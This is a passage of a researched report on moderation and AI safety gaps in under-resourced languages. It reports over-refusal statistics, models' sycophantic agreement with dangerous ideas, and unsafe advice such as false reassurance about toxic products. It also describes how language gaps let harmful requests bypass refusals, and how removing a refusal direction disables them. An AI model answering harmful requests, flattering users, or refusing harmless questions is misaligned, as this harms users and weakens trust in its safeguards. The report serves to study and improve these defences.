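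Fewer removals do not prove that people saw more harmful posts. The number of removals also depends on how many such posts people write and what the rules prohibit, and Meta had relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Many of the posts it stopped removing may have had almost no readers.

Prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, is a better measure of exposure. A Meta spokesman told AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). But if Meta measured prevalence under the relaxed rules, posts it no longer prohibits would not count. A worldwide average can also hide a large change in a small country. If Burmese posts received 0.5 percent of all views, and hate speech's share of those views doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the worldwide figure would rise by only 0.0005 percentage points.

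The Star also reported a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that threats against American lawmakers quadrupled after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that the group's researchers named greater exposure to political content as another possible cause. A study of American politicians is also weak evidence about Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar began its own test seven months after the announcement and had no earlier results for comparison.

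Meta cut back automated detection worldwide to correct a problem it had described mainly in American terms. The change probably weakened protection most in under-resourced languages. A classifier trained on few examples tends to have lower confidence in its decisions, so raising the required confidence discards more of its correct decisions. Relying on user reports makes this worse in countries where reporting works badly.

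### Which of these measures suit AI models

Forwarding limits have no equivalent for harm within a single conversation. If an assistant tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, slowing the spread of that answer would not prevent the harm.

Limits on sharing can still slow the spread of AI-generated text once someone posts it on a platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Pakistani network that used AI to identify targets, write in several languages and generate realistic video. WhatsApp's limits apply to AI-generated material too, but they count forwards of each message separately, so if someone has a model write a thousand versions of a rumour, each version can start a new count.

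The model's developer can restrict this kind of mass production directly by limiting usage. With a limit of 100 answers a day, someone who wants 10,000 versions needs 100 days or 100 accounts. But a usage limit doesn't prevent a single dangerous answer, and it can be unfair if the developer counts tokens instead of answers. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an Amharic speaker would reach a token limit after about a sixth as much conversation as an English speaker.

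Account bans carry over well for the same sort of deliberate misuse. A developer does not need to read Oromo to look for shared payment details, many accounts created together or requests sent at inhuman speed. WhatsApp looks for signals like these when it bans over 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. But bans do not help people who ask an honest question and receive a bad answer, and they cannot stop someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. People banned from one service may move to such a model.

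Withholding a feature would prevent more of the accidental harm because, unlike a cap on forwarding, it affects what the model does in a conversation. A developer could keep a model from giving drug doses in Bengali, or from making payments on instructions in Amharic, until native speakers had tested the feature. Facebook did something similar when it withdrew its Burmese translation tool in 2018.

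Software that withholds a feature in untested languages has to recognise those languages, and it can mistake Tamil typed in Latin letters for English. Withholding the feature would also deny help to people who may have no doctor nearby, and the developer might find it cheaper to leave the feature off than to pay for testing. The restriction should therefore be narrow and have a deadline. For example, an assistant could still explain the signs of an overdose while declining to calculate a dose.

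Handing a conversation to a human service suits emergencies such as a threat of suicide. If the assistant decides when to do this, the handover depends on its model or classifier recognising despair in the user's own language. A permanently visible button for human help avoids that problem, though people in distress may not press it. There also has to be a service that is open at night and has staff who speak the user's language. A helpline that answers only in English is useless to many people in rural Ethiopia, and passing conversations to the authorities could endanger people in a country at war.

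AI developers can weaken protection as easily and as unevenly as Meta did by raising, for every language at once, the score needed to trigger a guardrail.

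## Unsafe answers from AI models in under-resourced languages

Guardrails matter most when a model would otherwise give an unsafe answer. Many models give unsafe answers more often in under-resourced languages than in English, even when they write those languages fluently. Someone who asks a question in Burmese with no harmful intent can therefore get unsafe advice that the same model would not give an English speaker.

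### Why a fluent model can be unsafe

Models learn languages from the broad range of text used in their first stage of training, but safety training comes later and, as Mustafa and Wu explain, relies mostly on English examples. A model can therefore learn to explain almost anything in Bengali while seeing few or no examples of how to decline a request in that language.

Developers rely on English safety training carrying over to other languages. It does to some extent, because models represent the same question similarly across languages. But it carries over less to languages that were scarce in the pretraining text, so a lack of safety training data in those languages does more harm.

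Safety training can also fail because developers cannot score the answers reliably. Many use a reward model, a second program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and train the main model to give answers that score well. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that in low-resource languages reward models picked the better answer only 49 to 50 percent of the time. This is no better than chance, so training on these scores would reward unsafe answers about as often as safe ones.

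Teaching a finished model a new language can also weaken its safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues review 2025 work by Upadhayay and Behzadan, who saw this happen even when the new training text was harmless. A company that improves an open-weight model's Hausa may make the model less safe and not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

### Whether the model detects the harm

A model might comply with a dangerous request in Amharic either because its internal calculations do not distinguish the request from a harmless one, or because they do, but not strongly enough to make the model decline. An outside tester sees the same unsafe answer in both cases. In the first case, the model needs to learn more Amharic, while in the second it may need only an adjustment.

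In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested these explanations on three small open-weight models in 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The six with the least text were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model declined.

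| Model | Ten languages with the most text | Six with the least | Amharic | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 4.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 54.9 |

On average, the models declined 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the first group of languages and 43.9 percent in the second. In Amharic, Qwen declined harmless requests slightly more often (5.4 percent) than harmful ones (4.4 percent).

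A model represents each request as a long list of numbers, which changes as the calculation proceeds. The researchers took these lists from a middle stage and averaged them over harmful requests (*H*) and over harmless ones (*N*) in the ten languages with the most text. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*. They then scored any request *x* by how far its own list, *h*(*x*), points in that direction:

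*v* = (*H* − *N*) / |*H* − *N*|

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

A high score means that the model represents the request much as it represents harmful ones. The score is also related to the model's behavior. When the researchers removed this direction from the models' calculations, the models stopped refusing most of the harmful requests in the well-resourced languages.

In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, even in some languages where the model rarely declined. This would happen only half the time in a language such as Amharic or Khmer if the models represented no difference between harmful and harmless requests in it. But harmful requests scored lower in the under-resourced languages than in English or French.

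An invented example shows how this produces unsafe answers. Suppose a model declines a request when its score passes 6. In English, harmful requests score about 9 and harmless ones about 2. In Amharic, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but almost every harmful request in Amharic falls below 6, so the model answers it.

To test this explanation, Aziz and colleagues raised the scores while the models were running. The models then declined many requests they had answered before, though the increase had to be larger for under-resourced languages. This is good evidence that many of the failures come from a signal that is present but too weak.

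This result doesn't show that the models understand harm equally well in every language. The harmful and harmless requests may differ in subject, and a model could represent the subject of weapons or drugs without distinguishing a dangerous question about a drug from a sensible one. The models also answered some requests even after the researchers raised those requests' scores. All three models are small and date from 2024, and larger ones may work differently.

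### Whether the gap has narrowed

In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that models produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. That year, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with malicious requests in 19 languages. According to Lucas and colleagues, 1 percent of its answers were harmful in English, compared with 35 percent in low-resource languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. It also followed instructions only about 80 percent of the time in these languages, compared with nearly always in English.

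In the more recent experiment by Aziz and colleagues, models failed to decline 12.1 percent of harmful requests in the best-resourced languages and 56.1 percent in the least-resourced, nearly five times as many. These figures don't necessarily show that little has changed, because a failure to decline is not always a harmful answer. A weak model may reply to an Amharic request with nonsense. The ratio between the two rates can also mislead. It was highest for Gemma, at more than five, although Gemma was by far the safest of the three models in all six under-resourced languages. Gemma failed so rarely in English and similar languages that even a moderate number of failures elsewhere produced a high ratio.

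*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a narrower gap in a small test of one open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3 percent) to 375 requests in five other languages. The rates ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. The paper treats this gap as what remains after two more years of multilingual safety training. Because the test included only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4 percent. Software translated the requests and labelled the answers, so translation or labelling mistakes may explain some of the remaining difference.

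Government AI institutes have run a more careful test with people who know the languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the joint exercise, which was led by Singapore and included Kenya, Japan, South Korea and others. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, translated questions in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the models' instructions. Annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable.

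One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent, but the institutes did not say which model got which score. Results in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English ones, and English was not always best. On privacy, English trailed the best other language by about 8 percentage points in one model and 14 in the other. People can also exploit language gaps deliberately, and the institutes found that the models were least protected against such attempts.

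In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category of harm. A Kenyan business's choice between them could therefore matter more for its customers' safety than the average gap between English and other languages would suggest. But the business can't tell from the published results which model to choose. The institutes ran each language's questions only once and had few annotators, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

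Kenya's institute labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the institute did not choose the models or define the measures, and it based its findings on a list of harms that others had drawn up. A test like this can miss dangers that people in Kenya would have thought to include.

Leading commercial models do much better in the languages their developers test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) combines results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. In the Claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions, 99.53 percent of answers were harmless. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, no language had a failure rate above about 3 percent.

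Business customers who use the model without those instructions get less protection. Without them, 94.67 percent of answers across the seven languages were harmless, so the failure rate in one language could be as high as 37 percent. A gap that large is unlikely, since *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the same languages.

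The gap has narrowed a great deal since GPT-4, at least for Claude in widely used languages. None of the seven languages was among the six where Aziz and colleagues found the worst results. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and it averaged 94 percent. The experience with smaller models is a reason not to assume that safety in those languages is equally good.

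### Unsafe advice for ordinary users

Most of these tests measure whether a model declines requests that it should decline, but people with no harmful purpose can also get unsafe answers. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Inuwa-Dutse found in 2025 that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers and presented them as safe for people. These were individual examples, so they don't show how often the model gives such answers.

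When a Hausa speaker asks whether a product is safe, the question is harmless. Refusing to answer would be less dangerous than giving false reassurance, but it would not help the speaker. A good answer requires knowing what people in northern Nigeria call the product and what it contains. Raising a harmfulness score, as Aziz and colleagues did, would not provide that knowledge.

Some bad answers are easy to notice. When the institutes asked one model in Telugu whether a Japanese man was someone's parent, it gave a muddled biography of an American film actress, partly in English. Vij and colleagues found invented or meaningless answers more often in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili than in the better-resourced languages. A parent who got a muddled answer about a child's fever would probably ignore it, but would be less likely to ignore a fluent answer with the wrong dose.

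There is less evidence on medical questions than on crime. Fable 5.1 scored 66.7 percent on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 conversations about health, but Anthropic gives no breakdown by language. Anthropic also found that the instructions in its app noticeably improved the model's handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A business that builds a Burmese counselling service on the model without the app's instructions has to write its own. If the model follows instructions less reliably in Burmese, as GPT-4 did in low-resource languages, the service will be less safe than the business's English tests indicate.

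Another common failure is a warning followed by harmful detail. The institutes saw it in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and sometimes in English. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. An automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail helped the user test the man's DNA without his consent.

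Answers graded as unsafe are not always mistakes. Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for an illegal drug but then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's strict grading counted many such answers as failures, although they often discouraged drug use. A health worker might prefer them to a bare refusal, since the advice makes injecting safer for someone who will do it anyway.

#### Formal and everyday language

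People rarely write to an assistant in formal language. IndoSafety, an Indonesian safety test by Azmi and colleagues (2025), has questions in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages (Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau). Mustafa and Wu report that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers at substantially higher rates in the colloquial and regional versions.

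Colloquial Indonesian is widely understood, but a company that tests only formal, translated questions will mostly measure how the model treats people who write that way. In at least one model, the internal signal of harmfulness seems to persist when the style changes. The harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues had learned from other languages classified about 90 percent of the IndoSafety questions correctly in Gemma, but did much worse in Llama.

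#### Agreement with dangerous ideas

Users can also get unsafe encouragement without asking for instructions. The sycophancy test by Shah and colleagues, in which models chose between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply, included dangerous subjects such as illegal activities and substance use. Safety training held up no better on these than on neutral subjects such as technology and entertainment. On dangerous subjects, Qwen 2.5's preference for agreeing was 19.8 percentage points higher in the five languages with the least training data than in the well-resourced languages, compared with 18.2 points higher on neutral subjects. For Sarvam-M, the differences were 40.9 and 34.6 points.

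Gemma 3 12B, like Sarvam-M, did well mainly in the languages its developer had targeted. It preferred the agreeing reply 26.0 percent of the time in well-resourced languages and 26.9 percent in a middle group that included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. In the five least-resourced languages, it did so 39.2 percent of the time, though some of that rise may reflect confusion more than agreement.

Claude's tone can encourage users too. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's study of the values Claude expresses in different languages, Arabic ranked second to Hindi for warmth. hilaryan adds that Claude tended to defer to Arabic speakers and keep its answers short. According to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, Anthropic attributes such differences partly to uneven training data, with some languages better represented in professional writing. The company gave the example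 of a business plan that received different feedback in Hindi and Russian. Deferring to someone who plans to stop taking their medicine could do much more harm than giving friendlier feedback on a business plan, though a warm answer can still include a clear correction.

#### Harms that imported rules leave out

Developers' definitions of harm mostly come from American and European policy. IndoSafety adds seven categories specific to Indonesia, including supernatural beliefs, regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the country's official philosophy. None of these appears in the widely used harm categories of MLCommons or Llama Guard.

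Local categories of harm can also reflect a government's interests. A rule against separatism might stop a model from inciting ethnic violence, or from explaining why some Papuans want independence. Developers need local people to define harms, but should consult minorities and critics as well as officials.

It is hard to measure how many unsafe answers result from models not knowing local values. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53 percent of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese test that draws on ideas such as harmony and benevolence, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 percent on two other Chinese tests. FLAMES also used trickier questions, which could explain much of the difference. Tests that vary the cultural content and keep the difficulty constant would give a clearer measurement.

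### Models that decline too much

Safer answers can come with more over-refusal. On the LinguaSafe test, a Claude model gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also more likely to treat harmless questions as dangerous. Both results are what one would expect if the model were simply more cautious in those languages.

Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen declined 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8 percent of harmless ones. Its refusals seem to have depended little on whether a request was harmful, so making the model more or less cautious would not help much. Gemma declined 30.4 percent of harmless requests in Yoruba, compared with 1 percent in Swahili. The software that labelled these answers tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

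Recent Claude models rarely decline harmless questions in the languages that Anthropic tests. In the seven-language test, Fable 5.1 declined none without the app's instructions and 0.34 percent with them. The same instructions made its answers to harmful requests safer.

Filters around a model can do far more damage. Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It blocked 87.1 percent of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9 percent of harmless questions that mixed languages, which would make an assistant almost unusable in Bangladesh.

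The quality of a refusal also varies by language. The institutes found that models usually gave a reason or suggested a lawful alternative when they refused, but annotators thought this information was worse in Farsi than in English. Someone in distress who gets a refusal and a vague suggestion may not learn where to find help.

### Adding safety examples in more languages

The most direct remedy is to train models on safety examples in the languages that lack them. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested how much this helps in 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). They started with two Llama 3.1 models that other developers had altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. They retrained the models on pairs of answers, one a refusal and one unsafe, and varied the languages of the examples.

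The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got unsafe answers in the six less-resourced languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original training | 18.5 | 4.4 |
| English only | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Six widely used languages | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 2.9 | 2.9 |

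Training the larger model in all 12 languages worked far better than training it in English alone. In Slovenian, unsafe answers fell to 1.5 percent, compared with 19.8 percent after English-only training. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern. Krasnodębska and colleagues report figures in which the balanced mix gave the smaller model the worst results of the four mixes, although they write that it gave the best results for both models.

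The larger model may have benefited partly from seeing more examples, since the balanced training used 34,668 pairs and the English-only training used 2,889. But the mix without English had nearly as many pairs, 31,779, and left more than three times as many unsafe answers in the less-resourced languages as the balanced training did. Including every language therefore seems to have helped the larger model.

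Multilingual training can improve safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test. However, the preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal, so a model that had become too cautious would also have done well on harmful requests. Polish and Latvian are also much better resourced than Amharic or Hausa, so the experiment can't be used to predict the result in a language the model handles poorly.

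The quality of the examples also matters. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Training a model to copy a stronger model's refusals is riskier. Zhang and colleagues tried this with refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and ambiguous ones made some of the trained models easier to misuse, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Filtering out the ambiguous refusals reduced this effect.

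Examples written by native speakers should help most with problems such as the Hausa product advice, because a question translated from English will not mention those products. Researchers have shown that questions written by native speakers expose failures that translated ones miss. There is less direct evidence on how much safer a model becomes when developers train it on answers written by native speakers instead of translated ones.

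### Training for equal safety across languages

Another approach uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. In MPO, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2025), developers compare how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in English and in another language, such as Swahili, then train the model to reduce the difference. Lemofouet and colleagues report that MPO consistently outperformed two standard training methods on multilingual safety tests.

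Bu and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to represent the same request similarly in every language. This requires translated requests but no sample answers in the target languages, which are more expensive to produce.

Both methods suit the weak signal that Aziz and colleagues found, since they are meant to raise it to its strength in English. But they also copy the model's English mistakes. If the model fails to recognise an insult aimed at a Tigrayan in English, making its Amharic behaviour match will not protect Tigrayans from that insult.

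### Changing the model directly

Developers can also change parts of a finished model without retraining all of it. Liang and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of weights, the numbers set during training, that account for much of a model's safe behaviour. They calculated a correction for under-resourced languages, which reduced unsafe answers across eight languages in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with negligible effect on reasoning. Shin and Hwang (2026) improved safety by copying whole layers from a safer model into one that worked better in the target language.

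Aziz and colleagues left the weights alone and adjusted the calculations while the model was answering. Their program estimates whether a request is harmful, then raises or removes the harmfulness signal accordingly. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each under-resourced language to set the program's threshold. Averaged over the three models and six languages, the results were:

| | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests declined |
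|---|---|---|
| Original models | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| Adjusted models | 67.2% | 12.7% |

This is a large improvement for 64 examples. At ten minutes each, one person could write them in about 11 hours. The adjustment slowed the models by at most about 2 percent. But the adjusted models still answered a third of harmful requests, and they declined harmless requests slightly more often.

The local examples were essential for Llama. When the researchers set the threshold using only well-resourced languages, Llama distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well than before the adjustment. In Amharic, the share of harmful requests that Qwen declined rose from 4.4 to 32.2 percent, which is still far too low for a public service. Gemma's share rose from 72.7 to 91.6 percent.

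Lucas and colleagues argue that safety fixes made after the first stage of training cannot be enough, partly because reward models score answers in under-resourced languages no better than chance. They want developers to put safety material into the original training text, and cite reductions in harmful output of 78 to 89 percent. Their claim about later fixes is too strong, because Krasnodębska and colleagues got good results from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and Aziz and colleagues needed no retraining at all. Qwen's Amharic results do support the narrower claim that later fixes may leave most of the danger in place if a model has learned too little of a language.

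Adding safety material at the start is an option mainly for companies that build models from scratch. A business that already runs an open-weight model in Amharic could begin with the 64 examples, check both kinds of error, and switch to a better model if the result is as poor as Qwen's. It would still need pharmacists and nurses who speak Amharic to check its model's advice about local products and medicines.

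## How performance is measured and disclosed by language

A company that serves a hundred languages can publish good safety figures while failing badly in several of them, because small languages barely affect a worldwide total. Facebook's best-known figure for hate speech was also flawed because it left out any hate speech the company had not found.

### How 97 percent and 5 percent can both be true

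In October 2021, Facebook responded to press reports based on its leaked documents. Rosen (2021), the vice president in charge of the company's safety work, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that its own systems had found more than 97 percent of the hate speech it removed. This proactive rate was 23.6 percent when Facebook first published it.

Other employees had produced very different numbers. One internal document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, estimated that Facebook deleted less than 5 percent of all hate speech posted, and called even that "an optimistic estimate". Another estimated that Facebook acted on about 2 percent and predicted that, without a major change in strategy, the company would struggle to get beyond 10 to 20 percent.

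Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a third estimate, that Facebook's automated systems removed posts responsible for 3 to 5 percent of the views of hate speech. This estimate is not interchangeable with those that count posts, because a single post can have a million views. The excerpts also don't explain how staff estimated the total amount of hate speech. Still, all three estimates are so low that even if they were far off, most hate speech would have remained on the site.

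The figures are compatible because they have different denominators. If *S* is the number of hateful posts removed after software found them, *U* the number removed after a user reported them, and *H* the number of all hateful posts, then:

proactive rate = *S* / (*S* + *U*)

share removed = (*S* + *U*) / *H*

The proactive rate does not depend on *H* at all. The invented numbers below show a platform with one language that has no classifier.

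| | Hateful posts | Found by software | Reported by users | Proactive rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language with no classifier | 20,000 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0.5% |
| All other languages | 980,000 | 38,900 | 1,100 | 97.25% | 4.1% |
| Whole platform | 1,000,000 | 38,900 | 1,200 | 97.0% | 4.0% |

The platform can truthfully announce a proactive rate of 97 percent while removing only one in 25 hateful posts overall and one in 200 in the neglected language. If speakers of that language stopped reporting posts, the worldwide rate would rise to 97.25 percent. If the company instead built a classifier that caught 2,000 posts in the language, it would remove 21 times as many posts in that language as it does now, but the worldwide rate would rise by only 0.14 percentage points.

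Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Mark Zuckerberg had testified to Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94 percent of the hate speech it found. His statement was less careful than Rosen's, because a listener could easily take it to mean 94 percent of all hate speech.

The rate is still useful for tracking how much a company relies on its users. Meta relied on them more after it cut back automated detection in 2025.

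### Prevalence depends on who labels the sample

Rosen wanted people to judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of views that go to hate speech. He put it at 0.05 percent, down by almost half from nine months earlier. Unlike the proactive rate, prevalence includes posts that the company missed. It also reflects the company's efforts to show doubtful posts to fewer people, which removal figures leave out.

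Staff measure prevalence by labelling a sample of what people saw, so the result depends on how well they recognise violations. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If such changes can raise a measurement of nudity by about half, reviewers who don't know current Oromo insults could miss much of the hate speech in an Oromo sample, making its prevalence look lower than it is.

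Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make larger samples affordable in every language. But if the model that labels the sample has the same weaknesses in Oromo as the one that moderates posts, it will miss the same violating posts that moderation missed.

Meta's published figures are worldwide, but the company has also looked at individual countries internally. One leaked study, which CBS News quotes, called the rate at which Facebook acted on hate speech in Afghanistan "worryingly low".

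Two people could roughly estimate the prevalence of hate speech in one language in about a week by labeling a random sample of 10,000 views, at half a minute per view. The sample would contain about five views of hate speech if prevalence matched Facebook's 2021 average, and about 50 if it were ten times higher. Detecting small changes from one quarter to the next would require far larger samples.

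Even a figure for one language can hide differences between countries. For this reason *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day in eight languages, treats English tweets from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States separately.

The rate of wrongful removals also depends on the denominator. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, which is fewer than 100 million mistakes per 100 billion items. By mid-2026 about 9 percent of Facebook's removals were mistaken, a figure more relevant to someone whose post was removed. Neither figure shows whether Arabic speakers still lose more harmless posts than English speakers do.

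### The ads that Facebook approved

Outsiders cannot draw a random sample of what people see on Facebook, so the campaign group Global Witness tested the company's review of advertisements. In March 2022 it submitted eight ads in Burmese containing hate speech against the Rohingya, taken from the United Nations fact-finding mission's report. Some called for killing, and others compared Rohingya to animals. Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness had scheduled the ads for a later date and deleted them after Facebook's decision, so nobody saw them. Progressive Voice's *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022) reproduces the group's account.

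The company didn't reply to Global Witness. According to TRT World's *Facebook fails to detect hate speech against Rohingya*, the company said it had invested in safety in Myanmar and mentioned its ban on the army. Just over a year before the test, it had reported finding 99 percent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before users did.

Later in 2022, Global Witness repeated the test in Amharic with the legal organisation Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen. Its report *'Now is the time to kill'* describes how the team chose 12 posts that had already appeared on Facebook, with equal numbers targeting Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. The posts openly called for people to be killed, starved or driven out. When the team submitted them as ads, Facebook approved all 12.

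This time the company replied that the ads "shouldn't have been approved", that people and machines make mistakes, and that it can review ads again after they go live. A week later Global Witness submitted two more Amharic examples, and Facebook approved both within hours. Facebook could not have built a better classifier in a week, but it could have started sending Amharic ads to someone who reads the language.

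The samples were tiny, as Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness conceded after the Burmese test. If Facebook normally rejected three in ten such ads, all eight Burmese ads would have got through about 6 percent of the time. The 14 Amharic ads are firmer evidence, because even if Facebook normally rejected only one in five, all 14 would have got through only about 4 percent of the time. Global Witness also chose blatant examples, which should have been the easiest to catch.

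The ad tests show that Facebook's first check, before any user has seen or reported the material, failed on explicit calls for murder, but they can't be used to estimate how many such posts stay online. Facebook's claim to hold ads to a stricter standard doesn't necessarily mean, as Global Witness argues, that it must be even worse at catching hate speech in ordinary posts. Users had reported all 12 of the Amharic posts, and seven were no longer on Facebook, so ordinary moderation had probably removed text that ad review later approved. In Human Rights Myanmar's later test, more than half of the hateful posts disappeared within a month. The ads were also images of text, and software that can classify typed Amharic may be unable to read it in a picture.

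Language may not be the whole explanation. Global Witness also ran a test in the United States, reported as *Facebook fails to detect death threats against election workers in the US*. A more informative test would submit the same threats in English and Amharic, as both typed text and images, with perhaps 50 ads of each kind.

### The Myanmar and India assessments

Companies can also hire outsiders to examine their effect on a country. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) interviewed 60 people in Myanmar, as well as Facebook employees, between May and September 2018. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control, according to Warofka. Facebook published the findings that November and responded to the recommendations in each of five areas. BSR had urged the company to publish data specific to Myanmar so that others could judge its progress. Facebook agreed and released several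 such figures over the next two years, although most were proactive rates. Human Rights Myanmar found in 2026 that Meta no longer publishes enforcement data by country.

Facebook commissioned a similar assessment of India in 2019. In July 2022 Meta published only a summary, as part of its first human rights report. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* criticises the summary for omitting the recommendations and any commitment to change. Indian rights groups' main allegation was that Meta's moderation was biased, and Meta said the assessors had reached no conclusion on this. Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything more.

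Meta may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as protecting people who had spoken to the assessors, but it could have removed names and still published the recommendations. More than 20 rights groups asked for the full assessment after reports that Meta had narrowed the assessment's scope. Outsiders can't check those reports without it.

Even the Myanmar assessment did not measure how well Facebook moderated Burmese. Interviews can reveal why people don't report posts or which dangers staff have overlooked, but they can't show what share of hate speech a classifier misses, so a company also needs labelled samples.

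### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure by language. Under Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, very large platforms must report at least every six months on the staff they assign to moderation in the EU, for each official language of the member states. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that the platforms must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, says that measures of the accuracy of automated moderation should be broken down by language too.

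The first reports showed large differences in the number of moderators for each language. The Daily Dot reported that X had 2,294 moderators for the EU, of whom only 81 primarily spoke German, 52 French, 20 Spanish and two Italian. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that TikTok had 6,354 in the first half of 2024, with none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok said it covered at least one official language of every member state, which was possible without Maltese or Irish moderators because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland.

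Staff numbers measure a company's effort, not the quality of its moderation, because a moderator who knows a language may still judge posts badly. But publishing these numbers by language would have revealed that Facebook had only one reviewer for Burmese in 2014. Meta has consistently refused to say how many moderators it has in countries where English is not the main language, according to PBS's *Facebook's system approved dehumanizing hate speech*.

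The law does not help people whose language has no official status in the EU. A platform has to report on Maltese, which about half a million people speak, but not on Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak, or on Amharic, Burmese or Bengali.

Platforms' transparency reports have become easier to compare. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first round in a common format, which platforms published that February. According to the Commission, earlier reports differed in format, categories and dates.

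In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it would move its worldwide reports from quarterly to half-yearly to match the timetable set by EU rules. Human Rights Myanmar complained that Meta had not clearly explained the change. It also found only one public independent assessment of Meta's enforcement figures, although Meta had said such checks would be regular.

### What AI safety tests cover

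Researchers need suitable questions to compare an AI model's safety across languages. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 tests published between 2019 and 2026. Of the 27 that concern safety, only seven focus on under-resourced languages.

Most of the 37 tests depend at least partly on translated or machine-written material. Only eight consist entirely of native-authored data. Two are entirely translated from English, two are entirely machine-written, and 25 combine sources.

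Translating a test can change its content. SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, first used ChatGPT to translate its questions, but ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe material and altered some of the answers. SafetyBench switched to another translation service but still had to drop a category on sensitive topics, because the correct answers to political questions differed between Chinese and English.

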